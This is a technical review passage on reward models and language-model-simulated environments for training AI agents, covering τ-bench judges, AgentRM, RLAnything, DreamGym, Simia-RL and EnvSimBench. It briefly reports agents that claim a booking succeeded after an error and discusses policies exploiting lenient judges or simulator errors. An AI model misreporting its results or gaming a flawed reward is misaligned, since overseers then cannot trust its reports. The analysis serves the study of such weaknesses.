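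The test used 62 attempts at tasks from τ-bench, the benchmark with the simulated airline, and 52 of the attempts had failed. The generic prompt passed 9 of the failed attempts, and the new rubric passed 6. That is a reduction of one third, from 17.3% to 11.5%, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "roughly half as often". In one of the three attempts that only the new rubric rejected, the booking call returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent still reported a successful booking. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change.

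Three cases are weak evidence, because if the two rubrics were equally good, all three disagreements would still favour the same one a quarter of the time. The judge's reasons are also odd. For the failed booking, it mainly cited the criterion about customer authentication. When the criterion about tool errors was removed, the judge credited 5 failures instead of 6. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it passed 22 of 47 failures with the new rubric and 23 with the generic prompt.

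For training, the larger problem is that both versions passed only 2 of the 10 real successes, so 6 of the 8 attempts that the new rubric passed were failures. The new rubric makes this judge stricter but not much better at telling successes from failures. If these error rates held for every policy, the formula in the previous section implies that the score would rise by 1 − 0.115 − 0.8 = 0.085 points for each percentage point of real success. A policy that succeeded 50 percentage points more often would score about 4 points higher.

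Another option is to hide the agent's account from the reward model. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that receives only the task instruction and a video of the screen, with one screenshot per step, so the agent's reasoning can't mislead it.

About 23,000 of Song and colleagues' 53,000 training videos show agents attempting tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks in ordinary applications. OSWorld's checking scripts supply the labels for those videos. Most of the other recordings show successful work, so Song and colleagues created failures by having GPT-5.2 write instructions that sounded plausible for the same screens but that the recording didn't fulfil. To fit long videos into memory at a readable resolution, the system drops large uniform areas of the screen and parts that have hardly changed since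 it last kept them.

The starting point was Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model for text and images. The published percentages imply roughly these counts before and after training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 789 test videos | 67.7% | 84.7% |
| Failures credited, all videos (of 395) | 57 (14%) | 72 (18%) |
| Successes missed, all videos (of 394) | 197 (50%) | 48 (12%) |
| Failures credited, agent attempts on OSWorld (of 95) | 21 (22%) | 12 (13%) |
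| Successes missed, agent attempts on OSWorld (of 94) | 33 (35%) | 21 (22%) |

Most of the overall gain comes from recognising more successes, but the trained model also credits more failures than it did before training. On the agents' attempts, which most resemble the data in a training run, it makes fewer errors of both kinds. These attempts cover only ten tasks, though, and scripts labelled them. If the scripts miss valid solutions, as the web benchmarks' rules do, some of the 12 credited failures may be successes.

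Special training may also matter less as general models improve. GPT-5.2 and Seed-2.0 Pro, two general models with no reward-model training for this purpose, credited 13 and 14 of the same 95 failures (14% and 15%). Those rates are well below the GPT-4o judge's 24% on WebArena, though the tasks and the source of the labels differ.

### Judging progress

To score individual steps, a reward model needs labels for unfinished attempts, and these are slow and expensive for people to provide. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calculated these labels from final outcomes. It used WebShop and two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (science experiments), all of which return a reward at the end. It first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on expert attempts at a quarter of the tasks, so that the model would succeed often enough to learn from. This agent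 then explored a tree of possible attempts at the remaining tasks, with states as nodes and actions as branches.

The search repeats four operations. It first moves down from the starting state, at each fork choosing the next state s with the highest value of

V(s) + c·√( log N(parent) / (1 + N(s)) )

where V(s) is the current estimate of the final reward from that state, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours states that the search has rarely visited. At the end of the branch, the agent samples several possible next actions. From each resulting state it then plays several attempts to the end, and their average reward becomes that state's value. If four attempts from one state earn 1, 1, 0 and 1, the value is 0.75. Finally, the search updates the averages of all the states on the path.

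Xia and colleagues discard states with too few visits and train a second Llama model to predict the rest, by minimising the mean squared error

L = (1/n) · Σ (V̂(s) − V(s))²

where V̂(s) is the prediction and n the number of states. The label measures how likely this particular agent is to succeed from a given state. A promising state gets a low value if the agent usually wastes it. Because the labels are averages of the environment's final rewards, any fault in those rewards would also pass into them.

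Xia and colleagues tuned policies and reward models on one of three environments at a time and tested them on the other two. The tuned policies lost between 8 and 44 points in all six tests. The reward models were used to pick the best of five attempts, which improved results in four of the six tests, by 0.04 to 16.3 points, and lowered them in the other two, by 0.1 and 2.1 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that a policy overfits to the action sequences it has seen, while a reward model learns something more general about the value of states. The set-up also contributes to the difference, because a reward model can only pick from attempts that an existing policy made, which limits the harm a bad one can do, whereas tuning can make a policy lose skills it needs in other environments.

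A reward model trained on all three environments raised the average of an untuned Llama 3 8B from 52.7 with a single attempt to 61.5 when it chose the best of five. The average covers nine tasks, six of them new to the reward model. Prompting an 8-billion-parameter model to choose among the attempts gave 52.1, slightly worse than a single attempt. The reward model lowered the score on one planning game from 37.7 to 33.3. It also helped policies whose attempts it had never seen in training, raising the average of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 62.4 to 74.9. With Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the average by 7 points but cut the score on database queries from 80.0 to 48.3.

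Choosing the best of five applies very little optimisation pressure. The KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.8, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Xia and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so their results don't show whether the reward model's scores would stay accurate for a policy trained on them.

The reward model normally takes as input the agent's thoughts, its actions and the environment's responses, except the response to the latest action. A version given only the actions still reached 58.3, which keeps almost two thirds of the gain over a single attempt, so the actions alone are evidently enough to judge many attempts. But the list of actions is the same whether a booking call succeeds or returns an error, so a reward model that learns mainly from actions will tend to miss those that didn't produce the intended result. Its scores would also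 change little if the simulator wrongly confirmed bookings on full flights.

### Training the reward model alongside the policy

A reward model that stays fixed sees less and less familiar behaviour as the policy changes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, keep training it on the policy's latest attempts. On OSWorld, both start as copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A checking script gives each finished attempt an outcome O of +1 or −1, and the reward model votes k = 3 times on each step, with each vote S_j also +1 or −1. The step reward is

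R = O + (λ/k) · Σ S_j

with λ normally set to 1. The policy's advantages compare this reward across attempts at the same step number. Each vote, in turn, earns the reward model R · S_j.

If an attempt succeeds and the votes on one step are +1, −1 and −1, the step reward is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The positive vote receives 2/3 and each negative vote receives −2/3, so training favours the positive vote even though it is the minority. With λ = 1, the votes can cancel the outcome but never outweigh it, so whenever the votes on a step differ, training pushes the reward model towards the script's result.

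The system also uses a language model to make a task harder if the policy succeeds more than 80% of the time, and easier if it succeeds less than 20% of the time, for example by adding hints. The system keeps a revised task only if the success rate moves in the intended direction without overshooting. "Environment" here means the set of tasks, and the desktop applications still produce the responses.

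In the OSWorld results, "step accuracy" is agreement with a larger model's judgment of individual steps, and "outcome accuracy" is how well the step votes predict the script's final verdict.

| What changes in training | Success, familiar task types | Success, new task types | Step accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 40.4% | 16.1% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
| Policy | 48.3% | 19.8% | 86.0% | 55.2% |
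| Policy and reward model | 49.6% | 20.0% | 88.7% | 57.6% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1% | 21.3% | 91.3% | 60.4% |

About two thirds of the improvement on familiar tasks came from training the policy with a fixed reward model. The table also shows that a reward model can be much better at judging steps than at recognising a finished task. The final reward model matches the larger model on 91% of steps but predicts the outcome only 60% of the time. In the household simulation, raising λ from 1/4 to 4 when training the reward model increased step accuracy from 51.8% to 57.4% but lowered outcome accuracy from 62.5% to 60.2%.

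Wang and colleagues prove that enough votes will separate successful attempts from failed ones if p₊ + p₋ > 1. Here p₊ is the chance that a vote on a successful attempt is positive, and p₋ is the chance that a vote on a failed one is negative. This is equivalent to the condition f + m < 1 from the previous section. The proof assumes that votes are independent, but a reward model that tends to accept an agent's false claim will usually make the same mistake when asked again. With three votes, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a correct ordering is at most 53%, even if every vote is right.

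In Wang and colleagues' most striking result, a policy trained only on step votes outperformed one trained only on the scripts' verdicts. They conclude that an optimised reward model can provide better supervision than human-written outcome checks, which would remove the need to write a script for every new task.

The evidence for that conclusion is less independent than it seems. The reward model was trained on the scripts' verdicts, so the scripts still shaped the policy indirectly. The 230 familiar test tasks also appear to be the training tasks. The new task types are a better test, but the 5-point gain in the table came from the combined reward, which includes the scripts' verdicts. The reference labels for step accuracy came from a larger model in the same family as the reward model, given the same prompt. Step accuracy improved similarly when measured against labels from a different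 model, OpenCUA-72B, rising from 83.4% to 89.9%, but those labels were also generated by a model.

The comparison also changes both the source of the feedback and its frequency, since step votes score every action while the scripts score each attempt once. More frequent feedback can speed up learning even if each piece is less accurate, so the result doesn't establish that the reward model judges attempts better than a script. A stronger experiment would train the reward model on one set of tasks, use its votes alone to train a policy on different tasks, and have people grade the policy's final attempts. The same experiment would suit reward models that replace software tests.

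## DreamGym: one model predicts both the next state and the reward

The reward models in the previous section scored behaviour in environments that worked independently of them. In DreamGym, which Chen and colleagues at Meta and three universities released in November 2025, one language model writes the environment's responses and also decides whether the agent has succeeded. The agent trains entirely on this model's output and then has to perform in the original environment.

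Chen and colleagues used WebShop (the simulated online shop), ALFWorld (the household tasks) and WebArena-Lite (165 tasks from the benchmark with the copied shop and forum). "Real" here therefore means the benchmark's own software, not a live shop.

### From an action to a page and a score

The simulator, which Chen and colleagues call the experience model, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the history of states and actions so far, the task instruction, and k examples of similar steps from past attempts. To find the examples, an encoder turns the current state and action into a vector, and the system retrieves the stored steps whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The model then writes a reasoning trace R_t about what the action should lead to, followed by the next state and the reward:

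(s_t+1, r_t+1) = M(R_t | history, examples, task)

The reward is 1 at the final step if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. States are short lists of page elements instead of raw HTML. When the policy later works on real pages, a rule or a second model condenses them into the same format.

The paper illustrates this with a task about a software project, in which the agent must find the message of Jack's first commit (saved change) in April 2023. The agent clicks a badge showing the total number of commits. In its reasoning, the experience model labels this click "the intended action" and concludes that the next state should be a successful one, so it generates a page that lists commits. Two entries on that page, dated 2 and 3 April, have the same ID number, which may be a slip in the figure. When the agent clicks that number, the experience model opens the commit of 2 April,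 which is the one the task needs. A real website opens whatever the link points to, regardless of what the visitor is looking for, whereas the experience model is given the task and first judges whether the action was a good one.

One misjudgment can therefore cause both a transition error and a reward error. If the model treats an incorrect action as correct, it generates a page on which the action worked. That page then supports a reward of 1, whether the same model or a separate judge assigns it.

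The examples come from a replay buffer, a store of past attempts. The buffer starts with real trajectories, and the system keeps adding simulated ones so that the examples stay close to what the current policy does. Chen and colleagues do not describe any check on the simulated trajectories, so one in which a page wrongly confirmed a purchase could be used as an example when an agent later tries something similar.

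### A training loss without a reward term

To train the experience model, Chen and colleagues collected 3,600 real trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. A stronger language model read each trajectory, along with a flag for whether it had succeeded, and wrote a reasoning trace R* for every step, explaining why the action led to the state that followed. The experience model then learned to minimise

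L = E[ −log P(R* | s, a, H, D) − log P(s′ | s, a, R*, H, D) ]

where H is the history and D the retrieved examples. The first term penalises the model when it gives the teacher's reasoning a low probability, and the second does the same for the real next state s′. There is no third term for the reward, although the training data record one for every step.

The model can still learn something about success, because the teacher had access to the outcome and its traces contain hints about which actions lead to success. The verdict may also be part of the state text, since the paper's overview diagram shows a state next to the lines "Done: True" and "Success: False". But a verdict of a few words contributes little to a loss that covers a whole page and a paragraph of reasoning. Unlike the teacher, the experience model doesn't have the outcome when it simulates a new attempt, so it has to predict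 whether an action will turn out well and write the page accordingly.

The choice of trajectories matters here too. Most came from people, experts or leading agents, and the rest include random exploration. Random clicking fails in obvious ways, so a scorer that learned from those failures may have trouble scoring a competent agent that puts the cereal in the cart but never pays for it.

### Choosing new tasks by the variance of their rewards

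The experience model also writes new tasks, as variations of existing ones. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym calculates the variance of the rewards in a group of n attempts at the same task:

V = (1/n) · Σ (r_i − r̄)²

where r̄ is the group's average reward. With 0 successes out of 8, every reward equals the average and V is 0. The same is true with 8 out of 8. With 4 out of 8, the average is 0.5 and every reward differs from it by 0.5, so V reaches its maximum of 0.25. Chen and colleagues take a variance above zero as a sign that the task is feasible but still challenging. It also suits GRPO, which learns nothing from groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. A fixed limit on the share of generated tasks keeps the original ones in the mix.

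But an inconsistent scorer can also raise V, because V measures how much the scores disagree. Suppose a task asks for a product the shop doesn't sell, and all eight attempts fail in the same way. If the experience model marks four of them as successes at random, V is 0.25, the same as for a task the agent really solves half the time. If it marks each failure as a success with probability f, the expected V for eight attempts is (7/8)·f·(1 − f). At f = 10% this is 0.08, compared with 0.22 for a task of ideal difficulty and a perfect scorer. Marking successes as failures at random likewise raises V for tasks the agent has already mastered.

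Variance-based selection therefore steers training towards tasks on which the scorer scores attempts inconsistently. If the scorer credits every attempt at an impossible task, V is 0 and the task looks mastered. DreamGym has a language model pick the most challenging variation that still seems feasible, and for WebShop this model is given the product's attributes. However, nobody tries the new tasks in the real shop, and the experience model can list products in its search results that the real shop doesn't have.

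### Success in the real environments

The table gives success rates in percent. Each policy was trained with GRPO or PPO, using about 80,000 real transitions (single steps), no real transitions, or 5,000 real transitions after training on DreamGym's simulated experience. Chen and colleagues call the last variant DreamGym-S2R, for "sim-to-real".

| Environment and starting model | GRPO, 80,000 real | GRPO, 0 real | GRPO, 5,000 real | PPO, 80,000 real | PPO, 0 real | PPO, 5,000 real |
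|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.2 3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
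| WebArena-Lite, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5 7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

The zeros don't count the real data used to train the experience model. At about ten steps per trajectory, its training sets contain roughly 36,000 real transitions for WebShop, 52,000 for ALFWorld and 48,000 for WebArena. The survey by Li and colleagues says DreamGym achieves gains on WebArena-Lite "with zero real-environment access", but this is true only of the policy's training. Avoiding new real interactions at that stage is still useful, because other people's old trajectories are easier to get than fresh attempts on a site that has to be reset.

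WebShop provides the clearest evidence of transfer. Policies trained only in the simulator solved 58% to 68% of the tasks, on average 1.7 percentage points less than policies trained in the real shop. Policies that imitated real trajectories, without reinforcement learning, solved at most 36%.

On ALFWorld, simulated training did worse than real training in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average. It did about as well as imitation: GRPO in the simulator gave 62.1%, 66.3% and 71.0% for the three models, while fine-tuning on 20,000 real transitions gave 61.7%, 68.0% and 71.8%. Chen and colleagues describe the results on both environments as on par with real training, but that description fits WebShop better than ALFWorld.

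The DreamGym paper says that agents trained purely in DreamGym achieve success rates "exceeding 30% across all backbones" on WebArena, but the highest figure in the table it cites is 14.5%, or 24 of 165 tasks. The version published at ICLR 2026 has the same sentence and figures. The abstract claims an improvement of over 30% over all baselines, which is correct as a relative improvement. The smallest relative improvement, for Qwen2.5 with PPO, is 37%, from 7.3% to 10.0%. The sentence about success rates probably misstates that claim.

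The comparison with real training on WebArena is also less informative than it looks, because the real training went badly. Chen and colleagues could operate only four servers, which they restarted by hand after each pass through all the tasks. Some attempts did not execute properly, and WebArena's rules scored others wrongly, but all of them stayed in the training data. The resulting policies were hardly better than those trained by imitation. The two set-ups may also have differed in the help the agent received. The prompt that condenses WebArena pages also asks for an analysis of the next action, which is then included in the agent's prompt, but Chen and colleagues don't mention this help when they describe the real-environment baseline. The results therefore don't show that simulated training beats real training that works, only that it can beat a slow and faulty real set-up, though many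 developers have nothing better.

Adding 5,000 real transitions to simulated training raised success by an average of 7.7 points on WebShop and 7.0 on ALFWorld, but only 0.4 on WebArena-Lite. The combination beat training on 80,000 real transitions in nine of the twelve WebShop and ALFWorld comparisons, though Chen and colleagues write that it does so "consistently". Their claim of an improvement of over 40% holds only on WebArena, since the largest relative gain on WebShop is 15%. How much of the gain comes from the data being real is also unclear, because the experiments don't include a policy that continued training in the simulator for equally long, or one that trained on 5,000 real transitions from the start.

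Policies trained in simulated WebShop also did better on WebArena than models trained to imitate WebArena trajectories, and policies trained in simulated WebArena did better on WebShop than models trained to imitate WebShop trajectories. Performance dropped sharply when policies trained on either website moved to ALFWorld. Chen and colleagues put the total training effort for WebArena, including sampling time and GPU hours, at between a third and a fifth of that for training in the real environment.

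### Removing parts of the system

Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured real success again:

| Version | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| No replay buffer | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| No reasoning before the next state | 55.8% | 7.3% |
| No generated tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |

The complete system's scores match those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on WebShop and the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WebArena, both trained with GRPO, so the two columns seem to describe different agents. If so, removing either the reasoning or the generated tasks lowers the smaller agent's score to 7.3%, the same as it reached after training in the real environment. The generated tasks evidently helped despite the weakness in how DreamGym selects them. These experiments can't show how many of the selected tasks were feasible, or how often the rewards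 for them were right.

The amount of real data used to train the experience model also affected the result. With 10,000 real transitions, a model based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama brought agents above 50% on WebShop. One based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama needed 20,000 to reach about 55%. On WebArena, WebDreamer, a world model already trained on web pages, did better when data were scarce, but the Llama model caught up as data increased.

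In a separate test of the experience model, GPT-4o graded transitions from 100 randomly chosen trajectories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for consistency, variety, informativeness and freedom from hallucination. Removing the history made the model less consistent, and removing the reasoning step made its states less informative and more prone to errors. The complete version was best or close to best on all four criteria.

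This test measures plausibility more than accuracy. According to the published prompt, the judge, GPT-4o, saw the current state, the action and the predicted next state, but not the real next state or the reward. A wrong page can therefore score well. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), which trains world models to preserve the agent's decisions, gives the example of a predicted WebShop page that reproduces most of the real one but leaves out the product the agent needs. GPT-4o could not have noticed this omission without seeing the real page. It also judged each step alone, so it would easily miss what Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, call "silent state drift", in which the simulated state gradually becomes inaccurate and the rewards become unreliable.

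### A lower bound on real improvement

The paper's appendix contains a theorem about when an improvement in the simulator guarantees one in reality. Let h be the effective horizon, r the largest reward error and δ the largest transition error, as in the simulation lemma. Let κ be the largest KL divergence between the new policy π′ and the old policy π in any state. R_max is the largest reward per step and V_max = h·R_max the largest possible total. Then the real improvement J(π′) − J(π) is at least

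h·E[A] − 4γh²·V_max·κ − 2·(r·h + 2γh²·R_max·δ)

The first term is the estimated gain inside the simulator. A is the simulated advantage of an action over the old policy's average choice, and the expectation takes states from the old policy and actions from the new one. The second term corrects for the new policy visiting different states, which matters more the further it is from the old policy. The third term is the simulator's error, doubled because the simulator may underestimate the old policy's value and overestimate the new one's. The bracket is the simulation lemma's bound, except that the transition part is twice as large.

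With a horizon of 10, a largest reward of 1 and errors of 1% each, the third term is 2·(0.1 + 1.8) = 3.8. The first two terms together are a lower bound on the gain inside the simulator, which can't exceed 1 when an attempt scores either 0 or 1. So the theorem guarantees nothing at these error rates. For it to guarantee anything, both errors would have to be below about 0.26%, even for the worst combination of state and action.

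Chen and colleagues didn't measure any of the three terms. They report no success rates inside the simulator and no distance between policies. PPO and GRPO penalise that distance, but the theorem requires a limit on the divergence in every state, which the penalty doesn't impose. Chen and colleagues state that r and δ "can be made very small" with little training data, but they don't estimate either.

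The DreamGym paper also concludes from the theorem that a simulator needs accurate rewards and consistent transitions, but doesn't have to copy the original environment in detail. This is true of details that the condensed states omit, but a small δ still requires the simulator to match the environment closely on everything the states include.

### Simulated reward and real success

As described earlier, the gap between training score and real success consists of reward error (P_s − Q_s) and differences between the environments (Q_s − Q_r). Chen and colleagues report only Q_r, the real success after training. It is the most important of the three quantities, and it shows that simulated rewards were good enough to produce useful policies, at least on WebShop. But they never compared the experience model's rewards with real outcomes, so we don't know what share of simulated successes would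 have failed in the real shop.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *From Word to World*, using two of the same environments. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a world model on 40,000 ALFWorld and 70,000 WebShop trajectories, many more than DreamGym used. Seven agents, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then attempted tasks in the real environment and in the world model, and the researchers replayed the actions from the simulated attempts in the real environment. On ALFWorld, the agents succeeded in an average of 60.6% of simulated attempts and 60.1% of replays. On WebShop, the figures were 26.4% and 23.0%, so at least one in eight simulated successes failed when replayed.

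For some agents, the errors were larger than the averages. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 25.5% of its simulated WebShop attempts, but only 17.9% worked on replay. It ranked just above GPT-4o in the simulator, where GPT-4o scored 23.8%, but far below it in the real shop, 17.7% to 29.4%. The simulated lead is small enough to be chance, but this kind of reversal makes a simulator exploitable, and none of these agents had trained in it.

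Training can make such errors more common, and *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) tested for this in a game simulator. The simulator's predictions that a tower would fall were right 71% of the time on its training data but only 29% of the time on the final policy's own games. The same check on DreamGym would mean replaying the final policy's simulated attempts in the real WebShop. The replays could also help retrain the experience model.

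It is also unknown whether DreamGym's policies had begun to over-optimise. The WebShop training curves show success over about 140 steps, with the fastest gains in the first 40. Chen and colleagues mention no later decline, but they don't plot the simulated reward alongside real success. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how far a policy has moved from its starting point, the distance that mattered in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A policy slightly past the peak can score the same as one that hasn't reached it. The lower results on ALFWorld could mean that training stopped too early, went on too long, or used a simulator that was never good enough. Testing saved checkpoints in both the simulated and real environments would help distinguish these explanations.

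## Simia-RL: a general language model as environment and judge

Simia-RL uses OpenAI's o4-mini, a general reasoning model, to write every response from the environment and then judge whether the agent succeeded. Researchers at Microsoft, the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University released it in November 2025 with *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. o4-mini had no special training for the job, whereas DreamGym's simulator had to learn from tens of thousands of real transitions before an agent could train in it.

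At each turn, o4-mini receives the tool descriptions, one reference trajectory and the history of the attempt. It checks whether the agent's action is valid and writes what the tool would return. When the agent finishes or runs out of turns, o4-mini judges the attempt using a separate prompt, and its verdict becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

The paper shows a reasoning model, used as the simulator, inventing a response. An agent looks up an airline customer, a step that the reference trajectory doesn't contain. The simulator's reasoning is that it can take some details from the rules and the earlier conversation and fill in the rest with "plausible data". It returns a complete customer record, including a date of birth and "regular" membership. If the baggage allowance depends on membership, the simulator may have determined the correct answer to the customer's next question.

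### Results on office tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and tested it on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work in applications such as Word, Excel, calendars and email. The training data started from 76 single-application tasks and o4-mini's trajectories for them. GPT-5 and o4-mini expanded these into 30,000 synthetic trajectories, aimed at work across several applications, and the policy learned to imitate them. The policy then trained with GRPO for 64 steps on single-application tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The final test used two-application and three-application tasks in the real environment, OfficeBench's own software.

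| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Two-app tasks | Three-app tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Supervised training on invented trajectories | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning in the simulator added about 7 points on each set of tasks, compared with 3 points and 1 point in the real environment.

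The paper reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. Most of its OfficeBench scores are consistent with test sets of 51 two-app and 55 three-app tasks. If those are the true sizes, the simulator's lead over the real environment is two tasks on the smaller set and about three on the larger one, and each score has a standard error of more than 6 points. On three-app tasks, the simulated run stayed ahead throughout training, so the lead doesn't depend on a single checkpoint. But checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, and a second pair of runs could still favor the real environment.

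Gains were smaller on τ²-Bench, a revised version of the benchmark with the simulated airline. The average score on its airline and retail tasks rose from 40.1% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning in the real τ²-Bench environment, because that environment also needs a simulated customer. In their own version, o4-mini also played the customer.

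### Better teaching or an easier office?

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* uses a scheduling task to explain the OfficeBench result. When an action fails in the real software, the agent gets a short, fixed error message. The simulator instead explained that there was a conflict with a lunch break, and the agent changed its plan and earned the reward.

This could be because the explanations teach the policy better. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which all 16 attempts fail, but if an explanation helps three of them recover, GRPO can reinforce those three. The policy may also pick up some of o4-mini's skill from the explanations. As an agent, o4-mini solves 86.3% of the two-app tasks and 70.9% of the three-app tasks, far more than the policy it was training.

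The simulated environment could also be easier than the real one. A policy may come to depend on explanations that the real software never gives, and o4-mini may accept work that OfficeBench's checks would reject. The training score would then rise partly for reasons that don't carry over to the real environment.

The final tests took place in the real software, with its terse messages, so at least some of what the policy learned carried over. The simulator may still have been easier than the real software, since easy practice can help a beginner. Both explanations could be true, and the main difference between them would appear with longer training. If the simulator teaches well, more training should keep helping, whereas a policy that has mastered an easy simulated office would stop improving in the real one. The training run of 64 steps was too short to show which happens.

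A more informative experiment would keep the real software and have o4-mini rewrite only its error messages. If that closed the gap, the explanations would be responsible. The judge may also matter. The paper doesn't describe how the real-environment run computed its reward. If that run used OfficeBench's own checks, the two runs differed in both the messages and the judge.

Whether the message was useful feedback also depends on whether the lunch break existed. According to the abstract, language models can simulate feedback "without access to actual testbed data or APIs", but the published OfficeBench prompt has a field for the task's testbed data. If the prompt included a calendar with a lunch break in it, the message helpfully described a real conflict. Otherwise, the agent may have learned to obey a rule that o4-mini made up.

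Other developers make simulated environments harder on purpose. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, describes language models trained as simulators on more than 10 million interaction trajectories in seven domains, including web search, terminals and phone apps. Developers can instruct such a simulator to return incomplete results, so that the agent has to take extra steps, or to simulate a disk filling up halfway through an installation. The team reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone and partly credits these rare difficulties. An unrealistic simulator can therefore be useful for training, whether it is easier or harder than the real software, but an agent's success rate in it is a poor estimate of real success.

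### Checking simulated states against running code

EnvSimBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests how well language models reproduce environments whose correct behaviour is known. It defines *environment simulation ability* as the capacity to predict how an action changes the environment's state and what feedback the agent receives. The model gets the current state and the tool's source code.

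Liu and colleagues started with 191 environments written in Python, such as a fund management system and a login service with one-time passwords. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent and took up to 30 steps in each, while the software recorded the state before and after every call. The benchmark contains 400 of these calls, from 167 environments. Of these, 300 make between 1 and 12 changes to the state, and 100 leave it unchanged, 20 of them because the call fails. A predicted response is correct only if it matches the real one exactly, and a predicted state only if applying the model's list of changes reproduces the real state exactly.

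The table covers the 300 calls that change something. The last row is for a small model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task. Its figures are calculated from the published scores by group.

| Simulator | Correct response | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% |
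| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% |
| Specialised 4B model | 80.0% | 27.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 got low response scores largely because they often left out the formatting structure around an otherwise suitable message. When the state should not change, all the models got it right at least 99% of the time. With one change, the seven general models scored between 36% and 72%, and with five changes none scored above 4%. Accuracy partly recovered at seven changes, where some calls repeat a simple edit, such as blocking a run of dates in a calendar. Letting the models reason before answering raised the best overall state accuracy only from 42.3% to 43.5%.

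Exact matching understates how useful the simulators are for training. Some fields record the time of the call, which no model can work out from its input. On one password-verification call, Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but still failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off. But such fields don't explain most of the errors. Excluding the failures that involve them raises GPT-5.4's accuracy on calls with at least three changes from 19% to only about 25%.

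Silent state drift is the more worrying result for training. On calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right response in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. On the password call, six of the seven models wrote the correct response, but none produced the correct state. The agent has no way to notice the error, and if a later action depends on the missing change, the environment will become inconsistent or the simulator will invent something to cover the gap.

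Even so, the simulator's task is in one respect easier in EnvSimBench than in Simia-RL. EnvSimBench supplies the tool code and the correct state before every call, so errors don't carry over from one call to the next. The published Simia-RL prompts include tool descriptions but no tool code, and o4-mini has to infer the current state from the conversation and any background data it received.

### Invented rules and a constrained simulator

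Some errors in EnvSimBench resemble the possible lunch-break rule. One call adds three wildlife observations to a database, and the real program accepts them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected valid latitudes. On another call, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to complete a task on the grounds that it was already complete, but the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress.

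These errors make an environment harder, whereas invented successes make it easier. When asked to analyse only Toyota's stock, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported analysing two stocks and added a full set of figures for Sony. A policy tends to abandon actions that the simulator wrongly rejects and repeat those that it wrongly rewards, so invented successes become more common during training.

Liu and colleagues propose constraining the simulator by giving it the full state and the tool's code at every step, rather than relying on its memory of the conversation, and having it return a list of specific changes to apply. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 6,230 examples in this format, from environments outside the benchmark. Its overall state accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best general model, a difference of 12 calls out of 400. All the models in the comparison had the same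 state and code, so the result shows the benefit of the extra training, not of the constraint.

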